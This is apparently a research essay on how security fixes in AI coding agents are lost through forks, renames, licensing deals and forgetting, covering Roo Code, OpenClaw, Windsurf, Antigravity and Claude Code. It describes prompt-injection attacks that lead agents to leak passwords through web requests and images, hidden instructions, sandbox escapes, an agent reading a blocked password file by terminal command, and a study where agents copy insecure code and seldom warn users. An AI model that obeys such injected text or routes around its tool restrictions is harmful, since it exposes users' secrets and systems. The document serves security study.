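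OSV's matching by repository and commit is more precise, but its records for Roo Code's 2025 flaws list only Roo Code's own repository, not the forks. The records also have gaps for Roo Code itself. The zsh record gives 3.26.7 as the first safe version, but its list of individual vulnerable versions includes only one from the 3.x series. A tool that relied on this list alone would miss vulnerable versions such as 3.25.

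The 2026 records started with even less information. MITRE's Syntx record has "n/a" in the vendor, product and version fields, so only the description identifies the product. Other organisations can fill in these fields later, as happened for Roo Code, but they are more likely to do so for popular products than for obscure forks. Some databases keep a person involved. For example, the tracker for NixOS, a Linux distribution, produced only a suggested match for the July 2026 Roo Code flaw.

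A fork's version number may not show which of the original product's fixes it includes. Qwen Code, for example, started from Gemini CLI 0.8.2 but has its own version numbers. Suppose that Google fixed a flaw in Gemini CLI 0.9, and a database recorded every earlier version as vulnerable. Qwen Code 0.9 could still have the flaw, because its code split off before the fix. If Google had fixed the flaw in 0.8.1 instead, every version of Qwen Code would have started with the fix, including those numbered below 0.8.1. An empty search result for Qwen Code means only that nobody has filed a flaw under that name, possibly because nobody has checked it for Gemini CLI's flaws.

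Forks can also fail to replace the old name everywhere. The setup instructions for Slim Code, another renamed fork of Roo Code, still tell developers to download Roo Code's repository. Anyone who follows them will build the abandoned product, without any fixes that Slim Code's developers have made.

### From Clawdbot to OpenClaw

A name change alone can cause the same problem. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps, was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Guides, installed copies and forks from each period can keep that period's name, while databases list new flaws under the current one.

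One example is Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-41303*, which covers a flaw in how OpenClaw handled command approval on the chat service Discord. The owner could choose who was allowed to approve commands, but other people who could send commands to the agent could approve them too. Versions up to 2026.3.24 have the flaw and 2026.3.28 fixes it. The title and description refer only to OpenClaw, so the owner of an old Moltbot installation who searched for "Moltbot" could easily miss the record. Owners who did find it could tell from the date-like version numbers that an old copy predates the fix.

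A copy with an old name can still have newer fixes, though. One anonymous copy of the project is still called Moltbot but includes the change *fix(security): harden macos rawCommand allowlist resolution*. Before this change, the Mac version could approve a whole chain of commands because the first one was on the allowlist, much as Roo Code had done. A tool that checked only the name might wrongly report this copy as outdated.

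The repair is also simpler than most of Roo Code's. If a command contains any of the symbols that shells use to combine or expand commands, the program treats it as not being on the allowlist. Harmless commands with those symbols no longer get automatic approval, but the developers don't have to predict how a shell will interpret every complicated command, which Roo Code's developers kept getting wrong.

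## Licensed and acquired code: from Windsurf to Google's Antigravity

In May 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, told Windsurf about several ways to make its agent leak data. Google licensed Windsurf's code in July, and three days later Cognition agreed to buy the company. Google released its own coding agent, Antigravity, on 18 November, and a week later Rehberger reported that similar attacks worked on it too. Windsurf had released no fix for Google to inherit, so no fix was lost, but Rehberger's report may have been if Google didn't know about it before the launch.

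### Three deals in ten weeks

In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. According to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, the deal failed partly because Microsoft, through its relationship with OpenAI, would have gained access to Windsurf's intellectual property. OpenAI's exclusivity period expired, and Google announced its own agreement with Windsurf on 11 July. In Fortune's *The exclusivity on OpenAI's $3 billion acquisition for coding startup Windsurf* (2025), a Google spokesperson welcomed "some top AI coding talent from Windsurf's team".

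Google hired some of Windsurf's staff and licensed its technology for a reported $2.4 billion, without buying any part of the company. Accounts differ on what the money covered. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) says it was for both staff and licensing rights. Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* describes it as licence fees for "some of Windsurf's technology" on non-exclusive terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* says it covers the licence and several years' pay for the people who moved, which would reconcile the other two. The figures come from unnamed sources, since Google declined to discuss the terms. The contract isn't public, so it's unclear whether Windsurf had to tell Google about known flaws.

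Cognition announced its purchase of Windsurf on 14 July. According to Cognition's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025), the deal included Windsurf's intellectual property, product, trademark and brand, business and people. PYMNTS's *Cognition to Acquire Windsurf After Google Poaches Founders and Researchers* reports that the Windsurf team would carry on as before for the time being.

After that weekend, both companies could develop the code. Google had chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff. Cognition had the rest of the 250-person company, along with its users and the mailbox researchers had been writing to.

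### What Windsurf did with the reports

Rehberger's reports were about six weeks old when the company broke up. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration* dates one of them to 30 May. Windsurf acknowledged it a few days later and then stopped responding. Mohan was still running the company then, but nothing public shows whether he saw the report.

Windsurf answered some later reports but not others. Tenable wrote on 15 July, the day after the Cognition announcement. Windsurf replied on 23 July and asked Tenable to resubmit through HackerOne, a website that handles flaw reports for many companies. Tenable couldn't use the site, and Windsurf agreed to continue by email. On 1 August the security company HiddenLayer reported that text in a project could make the agent send a secret to an outside address, even with automatic command execution turned off. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory*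 (2025) records no reply by 17 October. Windsurf also didn't answer OX Security's October report about its outdated browser engine.

It took public posts for Rehberger to get an answer from Windsurf. In August 2025 he posted a finding about an AI product almost every day, and Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists four posts on Windsurf. After the first of these appeared, Windsurf's chief executive contacted him to say that the company was working on fixes. This was presumably Jeff Wang, the former head of business, who had become interim chief executive when Mohan left. The reports therefore did reach Windsurf's new management.

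On 5 September Tenable suggested a simple fix for one of these flaws, which was to require the user's approval before the agent fetched a web page. Windsurf's staff argued that workspace trust already gave some protection, because the agent doesn't work in a folder that the user has not trusted. Tenable replied in its advisory that this restriction stops the coding assistant from being a coding assistant. That seems right, because people have to trust a folder before they can use the agent at all, so the restriction won't protect many of them.

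Cursor's maker did fix a comparable flaw in version 1.3, released at the end of July 2025. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes how a prompt injection could make Cursor draw a diagram that sent the user's secrets to an outside server.

### Rehberger's five findings in Antigravity

Rehberger described five issues in Antigravity and traced two of them to Windsurf. A third matches his May report so closely that it probably has the same origin.

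| Issue | What an attacker gains | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model decides whether a command needs approval | Control of the user's computer | Antigravity's default settings |
| 2. The agent obeys text that people can't see | A way to hide any of the other attacks | Gemini models |
| 3. MCP tools run without approval | Use of every service the user has connected | Probably Windsurf |
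| 4. The agent fetches web pages without approval | Passwords and other secrets | Windsurf |
| 5. The agent displays images from any server | Passwords and other secrets | Windsurf |

Issues 4 and 5 both leak data through web addresses. To fetch a page or display an image, a program sends a request to a server, and the address in that request can carry data. An attacker who controls both the injected text and the server can have the agent read a file of passwords, put them in the address and make the request. The user sees little or nothing. For issue 5, Rehberger reused an example from Windsurf and got it working quickly.

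There is independent evidence that issue 4 came with the code. Antigravity's page-fetching tool is called "read_url_content", and Tenable's advisory gives the same name for Windsurf's tool. The shared name is weak evidence by itself, but Google had also licensed Windsurf's code, and the same approval step was missing from both products. Three separate research teams had reported this sort of leak to Windsurf before Antigravity came out.

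The link to Windsurf is less direct for Issue 3, the missing approval for MCP tools, because Rehberger's Antigravity post does not say that it came from Windsurf. However, his 30 May report to Windsurf describes the same gap. Once a user had added an MCP connection, the agent could use all of that connection's tools without asking, and no setting changed this. In his demonstration, a comment in a source file made Windsurf copy a message from a private Slack channel to a public one. Both products let users disable individual tools, but this helps only users who don't need those tools.

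Issue 2, the invisible instructions, comes from Gemini. Rehberger first reported it when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and in August 2025 he showed it in Jules, another Google coding agent. One of his four posts on Windsurf described a similar problem there, so Antigravity might have had it even with a different model. But Google had known about the behaviour in its own models for years, so it couldn't blame Windsurf.

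Issue 1 looks like Google's own decision. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), Antigravity offered three policies for running terminal commands automatically: run only those on an allowlist, run all except those on a blocklist, or let the agent decide. The last was the default. Rehberger got both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to download and run an outside program under this policy.

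Other researchers found problems in parts of Antigravity that Google had newly built. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack that used the agent's browser. The browser could visit only sites on an allowlist, but the default list included a public service where anyone can set up an address and read whatever is sent to it. Antigravity's file-reading tool blocked access to a file of passwords, so Gemini read it with a terminal command.

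### Google's list of known issues

Google warned users of security risks from the start. Two days after the launch, Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025) quoted a warning in the terms of use that the product "is known to have certain security limitations", including data leaks and unauthorised code execution. PromptArmor also found a warning about data leaks in the screens that new users click through.

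Google also published a page of known issues for researchers, which listed data leaks through prompt injection and command execution through prompt injection when the command policy was not set to "off". Reports of either did not qualify for a reward. In *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, Willison (2025) recounts that a researcher posting as P1njc70r reported the image leak in the first week, and that Google classed it as intended behaviour. Willison also describes the page as a list of problems that Google was working to fix. These two descriptions seem to conflict, possibly because "intended behaviour" was the nearest option in Google's bug tracker.

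Mindgard's experience suggests that the page was sometimes applied to reports it did not cover. Within a day of the launch, Mindgard found that a malicious project could make the agent overwrite a settings file that Antigravity reads at startup. An attacker's program would then run every time Antigravity started, even after the user had uninstalled and reinstalled it. The attack worked with the command policy set to "off", a case the page listed as one to report.

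| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 | Google releases Antigravity |
| 19 | Mindgard reports the flaw |
| 21 | Google closes the report as intended behaviour and points to the known issues; Mindgard objects, and Google reopens it |
| 25 | Mindgard notices that Google has widened the entry on data leaks, then publishes; Google passes the report to the product team |

The original entry mentioned only leaks through formatted text, including images. The new version added "tool invocation" and "other means", which would cover the page-fetching leak. Mindgard objected that Google had changed the page without telling it, and that even the wider wording didn't describe a lasting backdoor. The second objection is stronger. Mindgard also insisted that the flaw it reported was not prompt injection, because Antigravity is designed to obey a project's rules file. This point matters less,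 since the rules come from whoever wrote the project, who may be the attacker.

A list like this can discourage useful reports. PromptArmor did not report its findings to Google because Google had already said it knew about data leaks. But the page, as Mindgard quotes it, excluded Antigravity's browser agent from the known issues. PromptArmor's main attack used that agent, so Google might well have accepted a report of it. PromptArmor had also found three other leaks that did not need the browser, but it left them out of its post.

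### What the two makers fixed afterwards

By May 2026 a user of Antigravity was complaining about the opposite of issue 3. In *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, the user writes that the product asks for approval on "every single" call to a tool and offers no way to exempt a trusted one. This is one person's account of one version, but somebody who wants fewer prompts has no reason to invent them, so it is fairly good evidence that Google closed issue 3.

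Google also added a restrictive setting called Secure Mode, which some reports call Strict Mode. It runs commands in a sandbox, limits network access and keeps the agent from writing outside the project folder. Researchers found two ways to bypass it.

The first was through a tool for finding files by name. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* explains that Antigravity treated this tool as a built-in function and ran it before Secure Mode checked anything. The tool passed its input to another program without checking it properly, so an attacker could run code. Pillar Security, which found the flaw, reported it on 6 January 2026, or on 7 January according to The Hacker News. Google patched it on 28 February and paid a reward. Neither account connects the flaw to Windsurf. Antigravity's descent from Windsurf does not prove that the flaw was inherited,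 especially since Pillar says the same kind of mistake has appeared in Cursor.

The second concerned the folder where VS Code and its forks keep a project's settings and its tasks, which can run as soon as the project opens. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) reported that, as of March 2026, Antigravity's agent could still edit this folder without asking, even in Secure Mode. Microsoft's agent in VS Code has asked the user first since version 1.104, which came out before Antigravity.

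This may be the closest thing to a lost fix in Antigravity. If Microsoft's check belongs to its own agent, Google lost the check when it replaced that agent. If the check is in code that Google copied, Google missed or removed it. Google later added a similar check. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* on Google's developer forum, version 2.1.1, released on 22 June 2026, treats the folder as sensitive and makes the agent ask before touching it when strict mode is on. People who haven't turned on strict mode may not have the check.

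Issues 4 and 5 are harder to follow. Several changes would make the leaks less likely:

- Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* says that administrators can require approval before agents run commands or select links.
- A Google tutorial shows administrators how to restrict Antigravity to approved MCP servers.
- A list of permissions in *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission* has the command-line version always asking before it reads common password files, although the user had posted the list to report a problem with it.
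- Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records a permissions picker in October 2026 and, in November, an approval step before the browser agent downloads a file.

None of these establishes that the two leaks are closed for an ordinary user with default settings. The release notes often give only the number of fixes, such as "18 fixes" in the 9 November version. There is also some evidence that the repair is incomplete. In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, from mid-2026, a user says that the agent displayed passwords and contacted outside services without specific confirmation. Nobody has confirmed that account, and it could have involved a permissive setting. Finding out whether the leaks are closed would require rerunning Rehberger's tests on a current version.

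It is also unclear whether Windsurf is still vulnerable. Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks*, an undated rating that was online in August 2026, still describes demonstrated ways to leak data, but it may be repeating the 2025 research without new tests.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33069 · Codeium · Windsurf* (2026) describes a new flaw in Windsurf that let a malicious web page make the agent change the user's MCP settings and add a connection that runs the attacker's commands. Mindgard's attack on Antigravity, public since November 2025, had changed the same kind of file for the same purpose. Because the two products share ancestry, Windsurf's developers had good reason to try Mindgard's attack on their own agent, and they might have found this flaw months earlier if they had. The records do not show whether the two products share the flawed code.

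### Why Antigravity launched with known flaws

The simplest explanation is that Google had no fix to inherit. Windsurf had not fixed the page-fetching leak when Google licensed the code in July, and still had not in October. Rehberger had not heard of any fixes when he published in August. Google would have received any later fixes only if the licence covered new versions. On the present evidence, then, Google did not miss an existing fix. This doesn't explain why Google did not write its own, which Rehberger thought would be relatively simple.

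Google might not have known about the reports, which were in Windsurf's mailbox. If nobody at Google heard of them before the launch, this would be a case of lost reports.

There are three reasons to doubt it. Rehberger's posts on Windsurf had been public since August, nearly three months before the launch. Some of the leaders who had been in charge of Windsurf when the reports arrived were working at Google. Google had also received reports about similar leaks in Jules, the subject of one of the August posts. Google's reply to Mindgard that it "already" knew about the issue adds little to these reasons, because other researchers had been reporting flaws in Antigravity since the day it came out.

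Still, a company can have information that never reaches the people who need it. A former chief executive may not remember an email about image links, and the team building Antigravity may not have read a blog about a competitor. The claim that the reports went missing inside Google is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

There is better evidence that Google accepted the risk. The product launched with the warning about data leaks, so somebody at Google had considered the problem. Google also had a commercial reason to avoid approval steps. Its launch announcement promoted agents that complete whole tasks "without synchronous human intervention", and asking the user before every web page would have required such intervention. But the warning was general, and nothing published shows that anyone tested the page-fetching tool, understood what it allowed and chose to ship it anyway.

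Rehberger guesses that Google's security team "was caught a bit off guard" by the launch. The timing is consistent with this, since Google released Antigravity a little over four months after the licence, a short time to turn another company's editor into a product. According to Rehberger, Google began to document the issues publicly after researchers had started reporting them, and was still rewording the documentation a week later. If the security team had finished its review before the launch, it would probably have had the documentation ready.

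The last two explanations are compatible. Google seems to have known that its agent could leak data, decided that a warning was enough for a first release, and left the details for later. If so, issues 4 and 5 were unfixed flaws that Google came to accept as risks. The evidence that it accepted issue 3 is weaker, since the original known issues did not mention MCP approvals and Google appears to have added them within months.

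The explanation makes little difference to users, but it affects what would have helped. A better handover of reports would not have helped if Google had already decided to launch with the leaks. Requiring new products to pass the tests in published reports on the code they're built from would have worked under any of these explanations, if somebody had the authority to delay the launch.

### Marriott and Starwood

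The best-documented case of a buyer inheriting a security problem is Marriott's purchase of Starwood, another hotel group, completed in September 2016. Attackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since July 2014, but neither company knew. Marriott kept the system running and discovered the intrusion in September 2018, when a monitoring tool flagged an unusual query on the guest database. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office estimated that the attackers had reached 339 million guest records worldwide, and it fined Marriott £18.4 million in 2020.

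Marriott told the regulator that it had been able to carry out only limited checks on Starwood's systems before the purchase. But in November 2015, four days after the companies announced the deal, Starwood told customers about a different intrusion, which had exposed payment cards and gone unnoticed for 14 months. That gave Marriott reason to ask what else Starwood had missed.

The Marriott case is only partly comparable to Antigravity. Starwood's staff did not know about the second intrusion, so Marriott would not have learned of it even from a perfect handover. Marriott needed to search for the intruder in systems it did not know well. Windsurf's flaws were much easier to find because researchers had publicly described and demonstrated them, and Rehberger needed about a week to show that similar attacks worked on Antigravity. The Marriott case also involved stolen data, while the published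 research on Antigravity consists of demonstrations.

Marriott may be an exception, but the economist Nan Clement found that mergers coincided with more data breaches at American hospitals between 2010 and 2022. The chance of a breach was about 6% in the year before and the year after a merger closed, compared with about 3% for merging hospitals outside that period. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, since people combining two computer systems look at them more closely than usual. Hospitals also hold unusually valuable records and often run old equipment, so the result may not apply to other industries. The study supports the idea that mergers are a risky time for security, but it did not measure whether software fixes get lost.

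### Langflow, Flowise and Cognition

Two open-source tools for building agents allow a rough comparison of advisories before and after a sale. The database company DataStax bought the maker of one of them, Langflow, in April 2024, and IBM completed its purchase of DataStax in May 2025.

Langflow's developers fixed a severe flaw, CVE-2025-3248, at the end of March 2025, shortly before IBM took over. The flaw had let anyone who could reach a Langflow server over the network run code on it without logging in. Under IBM, version 1.5 began to require a key for most requests to the server, which blocked a range of similar attacks. The earlier fix still worked in March 2026, when another severe flaw, CVE-2026-33017, appeared in a different function. That function had to stay open to strangers because it served publicly shared projects, and the flaw let them run code on the server.

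Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, bought Flowise in August 2025. A month later, an advisory gave the highest possible severity rating to CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in Flowise's handling of MCP settings that let an attacker run code on the server. Version 3.0.6 had already fixed it. Flowise also had serious flaws before the sale, including one in 2024 that let people bypass its login.

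These histories do not show that the sales made either tool less safe. Both tools had severe flaws under their old and new owners, and the new owners patched both. A simple count of advisories would be misleading, because a famous buyer attracts researchers, and a larger security team may publish flaws that a small start-up would have fixed without announcing them.

Cognition is the clearest example here of a buyer that improved security, though slowly. In the first months after the purchase, Windsurf did not answer several researchers and was slow to update its copy of VS Code. By late 2026 its editor, now Devin Desktop, had overtaken Cursor on those updates, and its developers had disabled agents in folders the user has not trusted. These changes make many attacks harder, but they do not stop the page-fetching leak in a trusted folder. In September 2025, Tenable had proposed an approval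 step to address that leak.

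## Institutional memory: why a flaw that was fixed comes back

Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code in November 2025, but the flaw was open again by June 2026. Anthropic has been Claude Code's only maker, so no fork, licence or sale can explain the flaw's return. This makes the case useful for studying forgetting separately from the problems of handing code over.

Institutional memory here means what an organisation can still act on after its people and code have moved. It might be a test that fails if the flaw returns, a written reason for the fix, or a person who remembers the flaw and warns colleagues who are about to recreate it. A report that the company still has but nobody will open again doesn't count. A test works even when everybody has forgotten the flaw, but it covers only the situations its author thought of. A written reason can help with situations nobody foresaw, if somebody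 reads it. People can recognise the same mistake in a new setting, but they can't help once they have left the organisation.

### How a project's settings can run a program

Git keeps some of its settings in a hidden folder inside each project, and several of them specify a program for Git to run. One of these settings, meant to speed up work on large projects, specifies a program that identifies which files have changed. Git runs it during routine operations such as checking the project's status. Anyone who prepares a project folder can put a harmful program in that setting instead.

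Coding agents constantly check which files in a project have changed. The harness does this in the background, often as soon as the user opens a folder, so the attack needs no prompt injection and usually no model. Approval steps and sandboxes don't help either, because they apply to actions the model requests, and here the harness runs Git itself. According to OpenAI's description of the flaw in its agent Codex, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, the harmful program can read, change or delete the user's files.

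The attack works only if the whole project folder is sent, for instance in a zip archive or on a shared drive, because Git's ordinary clone command doesn't copy the sender's settings. That excludes most downloads from GitHub, but clients and colleagues do send each other folders this way.

### A 2021 fix and seven agents in 2026

Microsoft fixed this flaw in VS Code in 2021. From version 1.63.1, the editor runs no Git operations until the user trusts the folder. JetBrains fixed its editors in a similar way. *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* (Steven, 2022) then described the problem across a range of developer tools. Git's developers regard these settings as features and did not plan to change them, so every product that runs Git has to protect its own users.

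On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight findings of this kind in seven coding agents. Four were still open that day, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). The developer paddo collected the makers' responses in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026).

| Agent | Maker's response | State on 1 September |
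|---|---|---|
| Codex | OpenAI published three CVEs | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed |
| goose | Acknowledged the report | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Claude Code, at startup | Closed the report as a duplicate of one from the same day | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, review command | Closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Qwen Code | Accepted the report | Open in 0.22.3 |
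| Grok Build | Closed the report as a duplicate of one it had filed as "informative" | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | Did not assess the report after six contacts | Open in 0.21.0 |

Hermes Agent's developers fixed the flaw soon after publication, in a commit listed in OSV's *CVE-2026-71963* (2026), which is dated 3 September. Qwen Code began as a fork of Gemini CLI, but Manifold did not name Gemini CLI among the affected agents, so it is unclear whether the flaw came with the copied code.

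Cursor's editor is a fork of VS Code, so it inherited Microsoft's fix. Manifold's finding was about command-line agents, which are separate programs. But even in the editor, the fix should do little by default, because it depends on workspace trust, which Cursor ships turned off.

### How the flaw returned to Claude Code

Of the seven agents, only Claude Code is known to have had a fix that stopped working. The early part of its history comes from Nizry, a researcher at Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* examines what the program did before it displayed its trust dialog.

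Claude Code was checking the project's Git status before the user had answered the dialog. Anthropic stopped this in version 2.0.34, but Nizry then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the user answered. The most obvious ways to exploit them failed only because of how Claude Code happened to collect Git's output and which options it happened to use. An exploit using a less obvious setting worked. Anthropic fixed that too, along with a separate flaw that let Claude Code's own project settings run code before the dialog.

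| Date | Version | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1.0.105 | Anthropic fixes a related flaw involving the email address in a project's Git settings |
| 5 November 2025 | 2.0.34 | Anthropic stops checking Git status before the trust dialog |
| By 16 December 2025 | 2.0.71 | Anthropic fixes the remaining flaws that Sonar found |
| 30 April 2026 | | Sonar publishes its findings |
| 25 June 2026 | 2.1.193 | Anthropic releases a version in which Manifold finds the startup flaw again |
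| Late June 2026 | 2.1.196 | Anthropic fixes it again |
| 15 July 2026 | | Manifold reports another route, through the review command |
| 1 September 2026 | 2.1.252 | Manifold publishes, with that route still open |
| 22 October 2026 | | Anthropic makes the review command require trust |

The September 2025 flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025), had a different cause. Claude Code inserted the email address into a command without making it safe first. But the flaw should have alerted Anthropic to the same danger, because it also let a project's Git settings run code before the user had trusted the folder.

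The startup flaw fits the definition of an undone fix, although the evidence has gaps. Manifold confirmed the flaw in 2.1.193, but an earlier version may already have had it, and nobody has published results from running the same test on both 2.0.34 and 2.1.193. Still, the two companies' findings match closely, since in both, the same setting ran a program at startup before the user had accepted the dialog.

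Anthropic had a written reason for the fix in Sonar's post, which had been public for eight weeks when version 2.1.193 came out. A simple test would also have caught the flaw. In September, paddo put a harmless version of the setting in a new, untrusted folder, started Claude Code 2.1.259 there and found that the program had not run. If Anthropic had such a test in June, either the test must have missed this route or somebody must have ignored the result, but outsiders can't tell which.

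Anthropic's public notes would not have reminded anyone of the flaw or alerted developers at other companies to it. paddo read the entries for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 and every later version up to early September, and found no mention of Git or the trust dialog.

The review command, `claude ultrareview`, is a weaker example of forgetting. The fix was slow, but Anthropic already had an internal ticket for the flaw when Manifold reported it in July, so the company doesn't seem to have forgotten it.

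According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), this command has required workspace trust since 22 October. If the command can prompt the user for trust, it does. Otherwise it refuses to run unless a script explicitly overrides the check. On 30 October Anthropic added the same check to the in-session version of the command. The changelog does not mention Manifold, and Manifold withheld the name of the setting, so a direct test is difficult. The change should still stop the attack as Manifold described it, because that attack ran before the user had accepted the trust dialog.

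### Removing settings or closing the gate

A maker can defend against harmful Git settings by overriding them each time the product runs Git. Manifold recommends doing this in every background call, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. A maker can also block all Git operations until the user trusts the folder, which Nizry recommends.

Overriding settings thoroughly is hard. The developers of Codeep, a smaller coding agent, tried in September 2026, and Codeep's *v3.4.1* (2026) lists the results. They had to deal with about 18 kinds of settings that can name a program and eight parts of the product that run Git. Handling the settings separately in each part would mean getting up to 144 combinations right, although not every setting affects every command. Each new feature that used Git would add up to 18 more. The developers also had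 to check the settings of projects nested inside the main one, which Git's ordinary listing leaves out. They went through seven rounds of attacking and repairing their own work.

The three CVEs that OpenAI published for Codex each cover a different setting. A programmer who knew about only one of them could easily write a fix that left the other two vulnerabilities open.

Anthropic added the review command in version 2.1.111, after Sonar's findings. According to paddo, the command went wrong because it did not inherit the protection used elsewhere. Manifold's wording differs slightly and suggests that the command overrode some settings but missed one. In both accounts, whoever wrote the command had to remember a precaution unrelated to reviewing code.

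With a gate, that programmer would not need to know about the flaw. VS Code keeps its whole Git integration switched off in an untrusted folder, so a new Git feature is off there too. Because the precaution is built into the program, it stays in place after the people who designed it have left.

A gate protects only the operations that have to pass through it. Anthropic's 2025 fixes also moved Git commands behind the trust dialog, apparently a few at a time, since five still ran too early after the first fix. A programmer could later add another command that ran before the dialog without noticing, which may be what happened before June 2026. The code editor Zed had a similar gap in its mode for untrusted folders. Until version 0.227.1, a harmful Git setting could run a program even in that mode, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44465* (2026).

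Code copied into another product can also lose a protection that the original product provided. Eclipse Theia, a toolkit for building code editors, can include VS Code's Git extension. The Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse Theia] Arbitrary code execution via untrusted git repository configuration* reports that, up to version 1.69.0, the extension ran Git as soon as it detected a project, because Theia did not first require the user to trust the folder. VS Code did require this, so the safeguard seems to have been lost when Theia reused the extension. The Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse Theia] Git local configuration leading to Arbitrary Code Execution* shows that somebody had warned Theia's developers in writing about the same problem in version 1.45.0, 24 versions earlier.

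Gates that ask the user to trust a folder can also fail. The security company Rapid7 reported that in Claude Code 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, a malicious project could pass itself off as a folder the user had already trusted, so the trust dialog never appeared. Once the user trusts a folder, the gate offers no further protection. Datadog Security Labs found that a trusted project could make Claude Code's background Git checks run a program from the project before the user had typed anything.

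The sensible design therefore combines a gate in front of Git with one shared piece of code that overrides dangerous settings on every call. Claude Code may now work roughly like this. The security company grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* found the overrides inside versions 2.1.263 to 2.1.266. This suggests that Anthropic now does more than repair one call at a time, though it doesn't prove that every Git call uses the overrides.

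People can also remember a fix but forget which attack it was meant to stop. In October 2022 Git's developers added an optional setting that protects against a harmful project hidden inside another one. grith tested it against a folder that arrives with its own harmful settings, and the harmful program still ran. Someone who remembered only that Git had dealt with harmful projects in 2022 would turn the setting on and still be exposed to this second attack.

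### Copying code without forking it

Developers often copy a single file or function from another project. The two projects share no commit history, so Lefeuvre and colleagues' method would not find the copy.

The security company Oligo described a case of this in *ShadowMQ* (2025), involving inference servers, the programs that run language models and answer requests to them. Several of these servers passed messages between their parts using pickle, a Python format that can make the receiving program run code as it unpacks a message. An attacker who could send a message to the right part could take over the server.

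Oligo first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack, and Meta switched to a safer format in October 2024. Oligo then found much the same code in other servers, including vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. A comment in SGLang's file credited vLLM as the source, and Modular had borrowed code from both. NVIDIA and Modular released fixes, but Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable when Oligo published its findings.

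The comment in SGLang's file is good evidence of copying. For some of the other servers, the teams could have independently chosen the same convenient function from the same messaging library. Either way, Meta's fix would not have reached these servers automatically.

### Coding agents that copy flaws

Coding agents now do some of this copying themselves. In an ETH Zurich study, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested whether agents write less secure code when the surrounding code is insecure. They gave each agent the same task several times and changed only the security of the surrounding code.

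In one experiment, the agent had to write a new web application in a folder that already contained others. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The existing applications were unrelated to the new one, and the agent did not need to read them. The researchers prepared secure and insecure versions of the existing applications, then attacked whatever the agent wrote. The agent succeeded only if its application worked and resisted the attacks.

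The other experiment used real projects written in C and C++. The researchers took 20 memory-safety flaws that the projects had already fixed, deleted the code around each fix and asked the agent to write the missing part. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the task and insecure in the other. The researchers then tested the result with an input known to trigger the original flaw. This is close to what happens when a fix gets lost during a rewrite.

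| | Web applications | C and C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same three, plus Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Average gap in success rate between secure and insecure surroundings | 7.8 percentage points | 35.4 percentage points |
| Largest gap | 12.5 points | 49 points |

Every model did worse when the surrounding code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap in both experiments. In the C and C++ projects, it succeeded in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. The gap was probably smaller for web applications because the agents could ignore the neighbouring code. Compared with no neighbouring code, insecure code lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points and secure code raised it by 4.4.

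Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. In the C and C++ projects, telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. The agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, good and bad, instead of avoiding only the flaws.

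The researchers also questioned three of the agents after they had written flawed C or C++ code. In one copy of the conversation, the researchers asked the agents to review the code for bugs, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. In another copy, the researchers asked why the agents had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases the agents said they had followed another part of the project with a similar flaw. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence by itself, but here it agrees with the experiment, in which only the surrounding code changed.

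The agents rarely warned the user about the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of the cases where it had written the flaw, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. The agents often had the knowledge to catch the mistake but did not use it until somebody asked for a review.

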